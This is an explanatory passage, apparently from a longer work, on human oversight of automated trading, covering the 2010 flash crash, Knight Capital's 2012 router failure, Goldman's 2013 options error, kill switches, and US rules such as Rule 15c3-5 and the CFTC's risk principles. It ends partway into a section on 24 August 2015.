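Share prices kept falling after the E-mini had turned. Many market makers in shares used trading systems with their own automatic pauses, which took effect when prices moved too sharply or the data looked wrong. Once a system had paused, the firm's staff had to decide whether to switch it back on. The regulators' staff interviewed many of these firms and heard similar concerns from them:

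- The prices on their screens might be the result of faulty data.
- The firm might already have lost more than it could afford, or hold too much of something.
- The exchanges might later cancel some of its trades, leaving it with one half of a position.
- Its systems might not cope with the volume of orders.
- Something terrible might have happened that the firm had not yet heard about.

These worries were sensible, and a careful person would need several minutes to settle any of them. Some firms returned but offered to buy only at much lower prices, some offered to trade smaller amounts, and a significant number withdrew altogether. A few switched to manual trading, but with volume in many shares up nearly tenfold, their traders could follow only some of the securities they usually covered.

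When a trading system pauses, the person overseeing it changes from what Baum and Laux call a switch to what they call a gate, because the system stays off until someone approves its return. Pausing is prudent for one firm, but when dozens of market makers pause in the same few minutes, anyone who still has to sell finds no buyers. By pausing on 6 May, each firm may have reduced its own losses while increasing everyone else's.

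Retail investors suffered too. Firms that normally buy directly from retail brokers' customers began sending most of those customers' orders to the exchanges, where buyers were disappearing. Stop orders added more sales. "The real best bids shut themselves down," one trader told CNNMoney (*What hit the market?*, 2010). Many of the remaining bids were stub quotes, which market makers post at absurd prices such as one cent to meet their duty to quote when they do not want to trade. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, were worth about $40 but traded at one cent, while buyers paid almost $100,000 each for shares in the auction house Sotheby's.

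A New York Stock Exchange spokesman told CNNMoney that the day showed "the value of retaining an element of human judgment in the market". When a share's price moved by a set amount, usually between 1% and 5%, the exchange paused its automatic trading in that share for between a fraction of a second and a minute or two. During the pause, a designated market maker, a firm with special duties in that share, could look for buyers or supply its own money.

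This was human oversight, but it covered only one exchange, and the same shares kept trading elsewhere. Some people blamed the slowdown for sending sell orders to exchanges that had even fewer buyers. Nanex, a market-data company that published its own study of the crash, rejected that explanation. Noll's testimony suggests that pausing the E-mini was simpler because CME handled nearly all trading in S&P 500 futures, so sellers had almost nowhere else to go.

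### Cancelling trades that evening

Most shares traded at reasonable prices even at the worst of the crash. About two billion shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., and more than 98% of them traded within 10% of their 2:40 price. The rest could still amount to nearly 40 million shares.

After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel every trade in that period at a price at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. An investor who had sold a $40 share for one cent, for example, got it back. The cancellations covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, including many exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of assets and trade like shares. This is a rare case in which after-the-fact review undid trades instead of only recording them.

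But the 60% cutoff was arbitrary, and nobody knew during trading where it would be set. Suppose a share stood at $40 at 2:40 p.m. If an investor's stop order sold it for $15, the exchanges cancelled the trade and the investor lost nothing, but if it sold for $17, the trade stood and the investor lost $23 a share.

Cancelling trades could also harm people who had helped to steady the market. For example, a trader might have bought 1,000 of those shares at $15 and sold them at $30 as the price recovered. If the exchanges cancelled the purchase but let the sale stand, because $30 was only 25% below the starting price, the trader would have sold 1,000 shares without owning any. Buying them back at $40 would cost $40,000 against the $30,000 from the sale, turning an apparent profit of $15,000 into a loss of $10,000. Market makers knew that this could happen, and fear of it was one of their reasons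 for withdrawing, so the exchanges' power to cancel trades afterwards reduced the number of buyers during the crash.

Cancellation did not help investors who sold at a loss of less than 60%, or those who sold in a panic shortly before prices recovered. Firms interviewed for the staff report complained that the process was opaque. Later in 2010 the SEC approved clearer rules for cancelling trades, a ban on stub quotes, and the first automatic pauses for single shares.

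### Who or what caused it

The staff report described a crash that began with the fund company's order, with the behaviour of high-frequency traders coming in the middle. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested the part about high-frequency traders, using records that identify each trading account in the E-mini. They found that these traders did not cause the crash and behaved on 6 May much as they had on the previous three days.

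Their data show why high-frequency traders' ordinary behaviour was not enough to absorb the selling. The 16 accounts they classed as high-frequency traders traded more than 1.4 million contracts on 6 May, almost a third of the total, but rarely held a net position of more than about 3,000 contracts. The fund company alone was selling 25 times that amount. The high trading volume made these traders look like a large source of demand, but they soon resold most of what they bought. Kirilenko worked at the CFTC, so this is not a fully independent check on the staff report, but the account-level records make it strong evidence of how high-frequency traders behaved.

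*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* cites this finding as evidence that every automated system can behave as designed while the market as a whole becomes unstable. This is a problem for live monitoring, because a supervisor at a high-frequency firm who watched the firm's own program for unusual behaviour might have seen nothing to correct.

Nanex disputed the role of the fund company's order. According to Golub and colleagues, Nanex examined the program's individual trades and concluded that it had placed offers and waited for buyers, without selling into existing bids. On that account, the program supplied liquidity, and most of its sales came after the market had hit its low. Nanex put more weight on a flood of quotes that delayed data from the New York exchange, along with bad news from Greece and selling in the E-mini.

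Nanex and the regulators partly agree on the timing, since the regulators' figures put 40,000 of the 75,000 sales after 2:45 p.m. The program still sold the other 35,000 contracts, worth about $1.9bn, in the 13 minutes before. Offering contracts and waiting for a buyer puts less pressure on the price than selling immediately to the highest bidder, but each buyer who accepts such an offer is no longer available to other sellers. Nanex's evidence therefore weakens the idea that the program pushed the price down trade by trade, but does not show that the order was harmless.

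Waddell & Reed also defended itself, telling CNNMoney in May that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not intended to disrupt the market. It also pointed out that the E-mini had rallied during part of its selling, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Other sellers certainly mattered. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., investors reducing their positions sold a net total of more than 80,000 contracts, and the fund company accounted for less than half of them. Most plausibly, a very large order with no price limit reached a market that was already short of buyers, and other sellers and volume-driven programs then made things worse.

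Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara reported that a measure of "toxic" trading, meaning the risk to market makers of dealing with people who know more than they do, had risen before the crash. A reliable warning of that kind could give human supervisors more time than a price trigger does. Andersen and Bondarenko later challenged the result, arguing that the measure peaked only after the crash.

In April 2015 the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from his home near London, and his company of manipulating the E-mini and contributing to the crash, as FTF News reported. The CFTC alleged that he had spoofed the market with a program that placed large sell orders well above the market price and kept moving them so that they would not execute. It alleged that he did this for more than two hours before the steep fall on 6 May, with orders worth close to $200m. Sarao pleaded guilty to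 spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a US judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

His guilty plea establishes that he manipulated the market, but not how much he contributed to this crash. He had used similar methods on many other days without a crash, and his $200m of fake orders were small compared with the $4.1bn of real sales. They could still have made some difference because the order book had so few buyers.

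For oversight, the delay in identifying Navinder Sarao's role matters as much as his share of the blame. The regulators' staff spent almost five months studying that afternoon, but their report does not mention him. Even a detailed review can miss spoofing when reviewers mainly study completed trades.

### Crashes too short to see

Much smaller versions of the crash turned out to be common. Neil Johnson and co-authors examined 18,520 of them from 2006 to 2011 in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), an average of more than ten a day across the US market. Golub and colleagues, who studied many of the same events, give Nanex's definition. In a downward event, a share's price must fall at least ten times before rising, by more than 0.8% in total and within 1.5 seconds. An upward event is the reverse.

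Johnson and co-authors argued that markets behave differently at intervals shorter than about one second. Over longer periods, people and machines trade together using many different strategies. At shorter intervals, only machines can act; even a chess grandmaster, they noted, needs about 650 milliseconds to realize that she is in trouble. The machines have time to process little information, so more of them end up using the same simple strategies, and the price jumps when many buy or sell at once.

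Part of this result follows from the definition, which only includes events that finish within 1.5 seconds, too fast for people to do much in response. The claim of a separate regime depends instead on a change in the statistical pattern of the events as they get shorter. That change could be real even if the crowding of machines did not cause it.

Golub and colleagues offer a more ordinary explanation, based on how US exchanges handle intermarket sweep orders. US rules generally bar an exchange from trading at a worse price than another exchange is quoting, but they protect only the best quote at each exchange. An exchange can execute a sweep order immediately because the sender has separately sent orders to take the best quotes elsewhere.

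Suppose exchange A has buyers for 100 shares at each of $20.00, $19.80, $19.50 and $19.20. Exchange B has buyers for 100 shares at $20.00 and for 5,000 at $19.99. A trader sends sweep orders to sell 400 shares on A and 100 on B. The order on B takes the protected quote at $20.00. The order on A fills all four bids, the last at $19.20. The price on A has dropped 4% within milliseconds, even though B still has buyers for 5,000 shares at $19.99.

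To see how often this happened, Golub and colleagues analysed 5,140 events from four turbulent months, September to November 2008 and May 2010. They attributed 68% to sweep orders and about 5% to exchanges automatically forwarding orders to one another. They could not classify the other 28%. The average event lasted 413 milliseconds, involved 19 trades and moved the price by 2.45%. In October 2008, for example, shares in Goldman Sachs fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds, then immediately returned to their earlier level. The last 57 of the 58 trades were sweep orders.

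This is good evidence about the mechanism in those months but weaker evidence about all such events, because Golub and colleagues chose the months with the most crashes. The label on an order also doesn't show why a program sent so many shares to one exchange. Johnson and co-authors had argued that the events were not simply the result of a faulty rule for crashes. But sweep orders can buy as well as sell, so the sample's near balance of 2,760 upward and 2,380 downward events also fits Golub and colleagues' account. The two explanations are compatible, since crowded programs might cause price jumps by sending sweep orders at the same time.

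The two explanations point to different remedies. If the crowding of similar strategies is the main problem, regulators need to know what many firms' programs have in common, which no single firm can see. If sweep orders are the main problem, changing one rule could prevent most of the events. Wood, Upson and McInish found that sweep orders made up 32% of volume during the May 2010 crash but contributed over half of the price variance. They suggested considering a halt on sweep orders when the whole market is volatile.

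On either account, no one can intervene during an event that lasts 413 milliseconds, but each event usually does little harm. The average event involved about 14,350 shares, so if a $40 share moved by 2.45%, the sellers would have lost at most about $14,000. The public learned of these events only in late 2010, through a slow review in which Nanex went back through years of market data after the crash in May.

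## Knight Capital in 2012 and the case for a kill switch

For 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, an order router at Knight Capital, a US broker, made share trades that no customer wanted. Knight lost more than $460m. Its staff had time to step in, which nobody has during a price jump that lasts 413 milliseconds. Senior people noticed something odd as soon as the market opened, but they had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

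The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the SEC's case. Knight agreed to it without admitting or denying the findings. The router, known as SMARS, followed fixed rules and used no AI. Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares, and SMARS alone handled about 1% or more.

### One server out of eight

SMARS took in customers' orders, which Knight called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders for the exchanges. For a customer who wanted 1,000 shares, it might send ten child orders of 100. Something had to count the shares as the exchanges executed them, so that the router would stop at 1,000. The fault built up over nine years:

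1. Knight once used a function in SMARS called Power Peg, which had such a counter. In 2003 the firm stopped using Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program. Nobody tested whether Power Peg would still stop when it had filled an order.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker that had once switched Power Peg on.
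4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that called for a check.
5. On 1 August orders carrying the flag arrived. Seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders however many shares Knight had already traded.

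Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS. A working router would have stopped the 1,000-share order after ten child orders, while the eighth server would have kept sending them for as long as it stayed connected.

Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million executions in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 per order, for a total of more than 397 million shares. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented these trades.

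### Ninety-seven emails

| Time on 1 August 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From about 8:01 a.m. | An internal system sends emails that name SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled" |
| By 9:30 a.m. | A group of Knight staff has received 97 of these emails, and nobody has acted on them |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and senior staff see large positions building up in one account |
| After 9:30 a.m. | Technology staff look for the cause while the orders continue, and remove the new code from the seven working servers |
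| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops the orders |

The emails arrived at a rate of about one a minute for an hour and a half, and each named both the system and the old function. Other customer orders, meant for trading before the market opened, had triggered them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, its staff generally did not read them, and no one used them to diagnose the problem after 9:30. Messages like these help detect a fault only if someone has the job of reading them and knows what to do next.

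Once trading began, the unwanted shares collected in an account that Knight used for several purposes, including holding trades that its systems couldn't match to any unfilled order. Staff could see the account growing but could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Their main monitoring tool, PMON, made this harder. It gave no automatic alerts, so staff had to spot problems themselves, and it did not display the limits on each account, so they had to know those already. It also fell behind when volume was high, and its figures that morning were inaccurate.

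Knight tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, a natural response when a system fails on the first day of a new program. But those servers still had Power Peg too, and only the new code was protecting them from it. Customer orders still carried the flag, so removing the new code let the flag start Power Peg there as well. If the servers shared the orders evenly, the proportion going to faulty code could have risen from one-eighth to all of them. The SEC's order finds that the change made the problem worse, but it doesn't give the time of the change or measure its effect.

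Disconnecting the router would have required no diagnosis. Instead, the technology team tried to find the cause while the system was still trading, and every wrong guess cost money.

### What each minute cost

Knight lost $460m in 45 minutes, or about $10.2m a minute and $170,000 a second. If the loss grew steadily at that rate, stopping the orders after five minutes would have limited it to $51m.

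The assumption is crude. Removing the new code probably raised the rate of trading partway through. Large positions also tend to cost more per share, because the firm's own orders move the price against it. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all volume, and the price moved by more than 10%. If Knight instead traded at a constant rate but its loss per share rose in proportion to its position, the total loss would grow with the square of the time, and an early stop would have saved even more.

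| Orders stop after | Loss at a constant rate | Saved | Loss if it grows with the square of time | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10m | $450m | $0.2m | Nearly $460m |
| 5 minutes | $51m | $409m | $6m | $454m |
| 15 minutes | $153m | $307m | $51m | $409m |
| 45 minutes | $460m | None | $460m | None |

The SEC did not publish the losses minute by minute, so the true figures are unknown. Even on the less favourable assumption, a stop after 15 minutes would have prevented two-thirds of the loss. A person who took 66 seconds to notice, decide and act, as in the earlier invented example, would have limited the loss to about $11m.

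An automatic limit would have been faster still. When Knight stopped, it had bought $3.5bn more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold $3.15bn more than it had bought in another 74. Together these positions came to $6.65bn, an average of nearly $2.5m for each second of the 45 minutes. Knight had set a $2m limit on the account where the shares were collecting. At the average rate, the positions would have passed this limit within the first second, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could stop orders.

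A $2m block might have been too tight for an account with other uses. A $100m block would have taken effect after about 40 seconds. If Knight had then lost about 7% of that position, as it eventually did on its actual positions, the loss would have been about $7m. Knight had the technology for this kind of control, since one of its trading groups used strategies that shut down automatically when they lost too much.

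### What a kill switch does

A proposed US rule would have required a kill switch to disengage the trading algorithm immediately, cancel waiting orders and block new ones, according to the National Law Review's *CFTC Proposes Algorithmic Trading Regulations*. A program like Power Peg would keep sending orders if the switch only cancelled the waiting ones, and orders already in an exchange's order book could still execute if it only blocked new ones.

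A kill switch doesn't get rid of the shares a firm already owns or owes. After Knight's orders stopped, the firm still had $6.65bn of positions. Its purchases and short sales would partly offset each other if the whole market moved, but not if individual stocks did. A further 1% move against Knight in every stock would have cost it another $66m. Knight's own trading had also pushed prices out of line, so it was likely to get worse prices as it unwound the positions. Someone still has to decide how quickly to close the positions after using the switch, and that decision can take hours.

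A kill switch can also increase a firm's risk by interrupting a hedge, a position meant to gain when another position loses. Suppose a dealer buys $50m of shares from clients and begins selling $50m of stock-index futures to protect itself. Its program has sold $30m when a manager shuts everything down because of a fault elsewhere in the firm. The switch cancels the waiting orders for the other $20m. If the market then falls 2%, the dealer loses $400,000 on the unhedged $20m.

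Separate switches for each program reduce this damage, but whoever presses one has to know which program is at fault, and Knight's staff did not know. It might be sensible to use a narrow switch when the source is clear and a general one when it isn't, with the hedging programs stopping last.

### Who presses it, and when

Staff will hesitate to stop a system that may be healthy unless someone has told them beforehand how sure they need to be. They probably don't need to be very sure, based on a rough calculation.

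Suppose a needless stop costs $2m in lost business, a real fault costs $10.2m a minute, and one more minute of checking would settle which it is. If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, stopping now is the better choice when:

*p* × $10.2m > (1 − *p*) × $2m

Stopping trading is worthwhile when *p*, the probability of a fault, is above about 16%, or roughly one in six. The $2m is invented, and a firm would have to estimate its own figure. But a person who waits until a fault is probable will usually wait too long. An engineer is also unlikely to shut down a tenth of US stock trading on a one-in-six suspicion unless the firm has authorized her in writing to do so and promised not to punish a false alarm.

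A kill switch needs a trigger that staff can check at a glance. JD Supra's *CFTC Proposes New Regulations For Algorithmic Trading* describes a proposed US rule under which a switch would stop a system when conditions suggest market disturbances. A person watching PMON would have found that standard hard to apply. The SEC faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, which is a much more definite test. A router that has sold 50,000 shares for a customer who wanted to sell 1,000 is faulty, whatever the cause, and software can make the comparison and stop the router without waiting for a person.

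### The rule Knight was already under

US brokers already had a legal duty to control this risk. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with its first parts from July 2011. It applies to any broker with direct access to an exchange or alternative trading system. The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), sets duties that operate on very different timescales.

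| When | What the rule requires | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Before an order leaves | Reject orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit | No firm-wide limit that could block orders |
| Before an order leaves | Reject orders with a wrong price or size, and orders that look like duplicates | Checks on orders before they reached SMARS, but inadequate ones on what SMARS sent out |
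| Before an order leaves | Block restricted securities, unauthorized users and orders that do not meet other legal conditions | No violation of this part, though many of the accidental orders broke separate rules on selling borrowed shares |
| Immediately after a trade | Send execution reports to the staff who carry out surveillance | No violation of this part |
| At least once a year | Review whether the controls work, and have the chief executive certify that they comply | Reviews that ignored a possible fault in SMARS, and a defective certificate |

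The rule's most important words are "in the aggregate", because a limit on the size of each order would have let Power Peg's child orders through. The rule also covers mistaken orders that build up "over a short period of time". Knight capped prices at 9.5% from the best quote at the time the customer's order arrived, but this cap did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened.

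The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains when a person, rather than software, can check orders. Manual checks are enough if a broker on an exchange floor takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it by voice. If any electronic system helps to execute the order, the broker must use automated checks, so having a trader approve each electronic order doesn't satisfy the rule.

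People still choose the limits. The staff expect a broker to use reasonable business judgment and to be able to explain why it chose each amount and how that amount meaningfully restricts its losses. During the day, only the broker that provides the access may adjust the controls, and it cannot delegate this to the customer whose orders they restrict. The rule does not mention a kill switch, although European rules require one.

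The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply and that the firm has carried out its review. Knight's experience suggests that this signature is weak evidence of compliance. Its chief executive signed in March 2012, five months before the accident. Because of a drafting error, the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that the mistake was unintentional and that the chief executive believed the controls met the rule. The eight senior employees who had signed similar statements beneath him believed this too.

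Knight's reviews had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Nobody had asked what would happen if SMARS, its order router, failed. Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and generated quotes from it on Monday morning, losing nearly $7.5m. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether other systems could also send wrong orders. After-the-fact review is supposed to catch this kind of weakness, and Knight had nine months to do so before SMARS failed in 2012.

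Knight agreed to pay $12m in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the accident cost the firm, so the later examination of Knight's controls was probably more useful to other brokers than the fine was as a deterrent. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, capital limits and incident response procedures.

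### Goldman Sachs, August 2013

Goldman Sachs had automatic blocks that worked, but its staff switched them off. The bank had introduced software to match its own options orders with clients' orders. The bank's orders were supposed to stay inside the bank until a suitable client order appeared. On 20 August 2013 a configuration error turned them into live orders, all priced at $1 regardless of the option's value. According to the SEC (2015), Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to the options exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began.

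Goldman's systems had "circuit breakers" that cut off outgoing orders when the message rate passed a certain limit, and these were unrelated to market-wide halts. An employee lifted several of these blocks. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reported that he worked in "Mission Control", a unit that monitored the bank's trading systems, and that he lifted the blocks because he believed he had the authority and nobody objected. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* adds that staff lifted blocks repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterward.

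Other people at Goldman had meanwhile noticed the error. They stopped new orders before the open and began cancelling those already sent, but ran out of time. Within minutes of the open, the exchanges executed trades in about 1.5 million contracts covering 150 million shares. Goldman faced a possible loss of $500m. The exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices under their rules for obvious errors, and the final loss was about $38m. Correction after the fact had also helped some investors after the flash crash. Here it removed more than 90% of the possible loss, but Goldman couldn't count on the exchanges beforehand to decide in its favour.

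In the vocabulary of pre-trade controls, these blocks were hard for the trading program but soft for the employee, who could lift them. Someone needs to be able to lift a block, because a burst of messages may be legitimate. But Goldman had not properly circulated its policy on lifting the blocks, and those responsible did not fully understand it. Requiring a second person's consent might have helped, as it might have at Knight, and so might keeping the block in place until someone had explained the burst.

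Goldman's price checks were also much looser before the open than during the day. The SEC found that the daytime settings would have caught thousands of the $1 orders. Separately from the accident, Goldman calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes and had no automatic way to stop orders when it went over its limit. At the average pace of Knight's accident, a firm could build up $4.4bn of positions between two such calculations. Goldman paid a $7m penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

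People can also weaken a block gradually. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion piece about AI agents in investment management, warns that firms may widen an agent's limits to reduce the number of human overrides and never tighten them again. It doesn't document a case of this happening to an agent. But firms do have an incentive to loosen limits, because every false alarm interrupts someone's work and a limit that is too loose causes no trouble until a fault occurs.

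### Regulation AT and what replaced it

Rule 15c3-5 doesn't cover ordinary futures, which the CFTC regulates. Since 2012 the CFTC had required futures brokers to screen orders automatically against risk limits, but many firms that traded with their own money were not registered with it. In December 2015 it proposed much broader duties in *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), usually called Regulation AT. In its data for roughly the two years to October 2014, automated systems were on at least one side of more than 60% of futures volume. The share was almost 80% in currency futures and at least 38% even in agricultural ones.

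The proposal called for pre-trade controls at the trading firm, its broker and the exchange. Trading firms would have needed limits on the price, size and frequency of their orders, as well as a kill switch. They would also have had to test their systems away from the live market, monitor them in real time and train designated staff. The same controls would have applied to fast and slow algorithms.

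Most of the industry objected. Critics considered the three layers redundant, the controls too detailed and the costs too high for the benefits. They particularly disliked two other provisions, which would have required some firms that held no customer money to register and allowed the CFTC to demand a firm's source code without a subpoena. In November 2016 the CFTC reduced the three layers to two and changed the source code provisions, but the objections continued.

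The layers were less redundant than the critics suggested, because the trading firm, its broker and the exchange each have different information. The firm can compare its orders with what it intended, the broker knows how much the firm can afford to lose, and the exchange can see whether the orders are disrupting the wider market. The source code provision was harder to defend as a safety measure. Knight's old code was dangerous only in combination with a reused flag and a server that had missed the update, and an official reading the program might well not have noticed this. Source code reveals even less about a learned model, since much of the model's behaviour comes from its training.

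FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) reported that the commissioners voted 3–2 on 25 June 2020 to drop the rule. In the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), Chairman Heath Tarbert objected that the rule would have locked in a list of controls drawn up in 2015, though futures volumes had since grown by more than half. He also rejected the rule's assumption that automated trading was inherently riskier than other electronic trading, in which people can enter wrong orders by hand.

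On the same day the commissioners voted 4–1 to propose a shorter set of principles, which they adopted on 8 December 2020, as Rosen (2020), in *CFTC approves electronic trading and bankruptcy rulemakings in year’s final open meeting*, reported. The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) gave exchanges until 12 July 2021 to comply. The principles apply to exchanges, not directly to trading firms:

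- An exchange must have rules for its traders that aim to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading.
- It must apply pre-trade risk controls to every electronic order, including those that people enter by hand.
- It must promptly notify the CFTC of any significant disruption.

An exchange complies if its rules and controls are reasonably designed for these purposes. The CFTC chose not to define "market disruption" formally, so that its meaning could change with the market. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the principles too imprecise to enforce. It and other critics also argued that exchanges, which earn money from trading, have different incentives from a public regulator. The CFTC answered that it examines exchanges regularly and had enforced similar principles against a clearing house in 2019. It also believed that exchanges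 were already dealing with most, if not all, of the risks, and listed kill switches among the tools in use. If so, the principles made little immediate difference, but they give the CFTC grounds to act if an exchange fails to keep its controls up to date.

Putting the duty on exchanges makes more sense for futures than for shares. CME sees nearly every order for the E-mini, whereas Knight's router sent orders to several venues. But even a futures exchange can't tell that a firm has traded thousands of times more than its customers asked for, because only the firm has that evidence. An exchange may catch a flood of messages or an absurd price and still miss a steady stream of ordinary-looking mistakes. Regulation AT would have made the trading firm or its broker responsible for catching those mistakes. Under the principles, a firm that trades futures with its own money decides who may press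 its stop button, and when, unless its exchange or broker sets terms.

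## Three flash events from 2014 to 2016: Treasuries, exchange-traded funds and sterling

Knight Capital could have ended its accident by disconnecting one router. In three later episodes, investigators found no single firm or program that anyone could have switched off. The episodes hit US government bonds in October 2014, US exchange-traded funds in August 2015 and the pound in October 2016. Each time, prices moved sharply and largely recovered within minutes. The official accounts describe automated trading in general and do not blame AI for any of the three.

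By 2014 the share and futures exchanges had many automatic pauses, but each pause covered only its own market or security. In 2015 and 2016, stopping one part of a market seems to have made trading harder for the people and programs still active in the rest.

### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

Treasuries are bonds that the US government sells to borrow money. Traders usually quote them by yield, the annual return to someone who buys at today's price and holds the bond until the government repays it. The yield falls when the price rises. On 15 October 2014 the yield on the ten-year Treasury fell from 2.02% at 9:33 a.m. to 1.86% about six minutes later, then rose back to 1.99% by 9:45.

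A drop of 0.16 percentage points in the yield raises the price of a ten-year note by roughly 1.4%. That would be an ordinary move for a share, but Treasuries rarely move so far without news. Over the whole day, the yield moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points. The range had been wider on only three days since 1998, each time after a major policy announcement. The only notable news that morning was a slightly weak retail sales figure, released an hour before the sharp move.

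The U.S. Treasury (2015) published the main account nine months later, in a report by staff of five official bodies, including the SEC and the CFTC. The staff had order and trade records from the two main electronic platforms for Treasuries and from CME's futures market. These records were precise to the millisecond and identified the participants. The staff compared that day with 16 others.

Two groups did most of the trading. Principal trading firms trade with their own money, almost entirely through automated programs, and many are what earlier sections called high-frequency traders. Bank dealers also trade for customers and rely more on people. As prices rose, the principal trading firms' share of trading in the ten-year note reached 73.5%, while the dealers' share fell to 21.4%. The two groups protected themselves differently:

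- Principal trading firms kept their bids and offers close together but cut the quantity they were willing to trade.
- Bank dealers moved their bids and offers further apart, and for short periods they had few or no bonds on offer on the electronic platforms.

Either response makes sense for a firm that fears a loss. Together they shrank the order book for the ten-year note to about a fifth of its normal size. A trader placing a $100m order, which is large but not unusual in Treasuries, would have had to accept prices far from the best one. But trading never stopped, and volume rose to between six and ten times its average. Some firms switched off their automated quotes and traded by hand or by telephone.

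Some of the principal trading firms' programs kept offering bonds as prices rose and bidding for them as prices fell, which helps to steady a market. Others, about as important, bought as prices rose. The staff considered whether these buyers were market makers that needed to buy back some of the bonds they had sold without owning. Such purchases would have reduced the firms' exposure, but most of the purchases increased it, so these programs were probably trading with the trend.

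### A review that found no single cause

The staff ruled out several explanations after finding no exceptionally large trade, no sign of a mistyped order, and few stop orders. Two futures orders near the start were worth $300m and $210m, but orders of that size were common on other days and had not moved prices much. After the flash crash of 2010, by contrast, regulators could point to a single $4.1bn order.

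They also found oddities whose importance they could not establish. As prices rose, firms trading with themselves accounted for nearly 15% of trading in the ten-year note on the main electronic platform, against 5.6% on the comparison days. This can happen by accident when a firm runs several programs and two of them trade with each other. Near the start of the twelve minutes, a few firms that traded very little that day cancelled a very large number of futures orders, which slowed the exchange's computers for everyone.

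The third oddity came at 9:39, when prices turned. CME showed traders only the ten nearest price levels on each side of its order book, and the rise had just brought some large sell orders into view, mostly in 30-year futures. Those orders were already in the book, and most of them never executed. If they helped end the rise, it was because traders could suddenly see them. Between 50% and 90% of the futures order book was normally hidden, so even an attentive person with a good screen was judging the market from half of the order book or less.

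This review took place after the fact and under good conditions, but it still left the main question open, partly because the records were incomplete. They did not cover trades between dealers and their customers, or the markets for interest-rate swaps and options, where the move might have started. Even complete trade records would show only what each firm did and when, not which of thousands of near-simultaneous reactions mattered.

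Review worked well at Knight because there was a fault to find, but it works much less well when the programs are behaving normally, as the high-frequency traders' programs were in 2010.

No regulator could watch the whole event as it happened. The CFTC routinely received detailed records of futures trades, but responsibility for the bonds themselves was split among several agencies. The agencies' staff acknowledged that each agency often had only a partial view and proposed a standing agreement to share data. No one could have stopped the whole market, because the electronic platforms for the bonds had no circuit breakers. CME had them for futures, but none took effect that morning.

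### How limit up-limit down works

US exchanges already had a common rule for sudden moves in a single security, called "limit up-limit down". They phased it in from April 2013 as a more finely tuned version of the single-share pauses that followed the 2010 crash. Gerig and Murphy (2016), both then economists at the SEC, explain in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* how the rule worked at the time.

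1. **Reference price.** This began as the opening price on the exchange that listed the security. Afterwards it was the average trade price over the previous five minutes, updated whenever that average had moved at least 1% away.
2. **Bands.** These were the lowest and highest prices at which anyone could trade. For large companies and all but the least traded funds, they lay 5% either side of the reference price for most of the day. For most other securities the figure was 10%. Both figures doubled in the first 15 minutes and the last 25.
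3. **Limit state.** If the lowest offer fell to the lower band, or the highest bid rose to the upper one, a 15-second countdown began.
4. **Pause.** If the price was still stuck at the band after 15 seconds, trading in that security stopped everywhere, on and off the exchanges, for at least five minutes.

Suppose a large company's reference price is $40, so its bands are $38 and $42. A mistaken order to sell at any price can push the share down to $38 but no further, whereas in 2010 some $40 shares traded at one cent. If buyers take everything on offer at $38 within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise it pauses for at least five minutes, which gives people time to find out what is happening.

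### Funds that stopped without their shares

The rule's first severe test came on Monday 24 August 2015. Fears of a slowdown in China had led to selling around the world, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015) called the day the first true opportunity to assess the reforms that followed the flash crash. They were writing for BlackRock, a fund manager that sells exchange-traded funds and so had an interest in how the reforms were judged.

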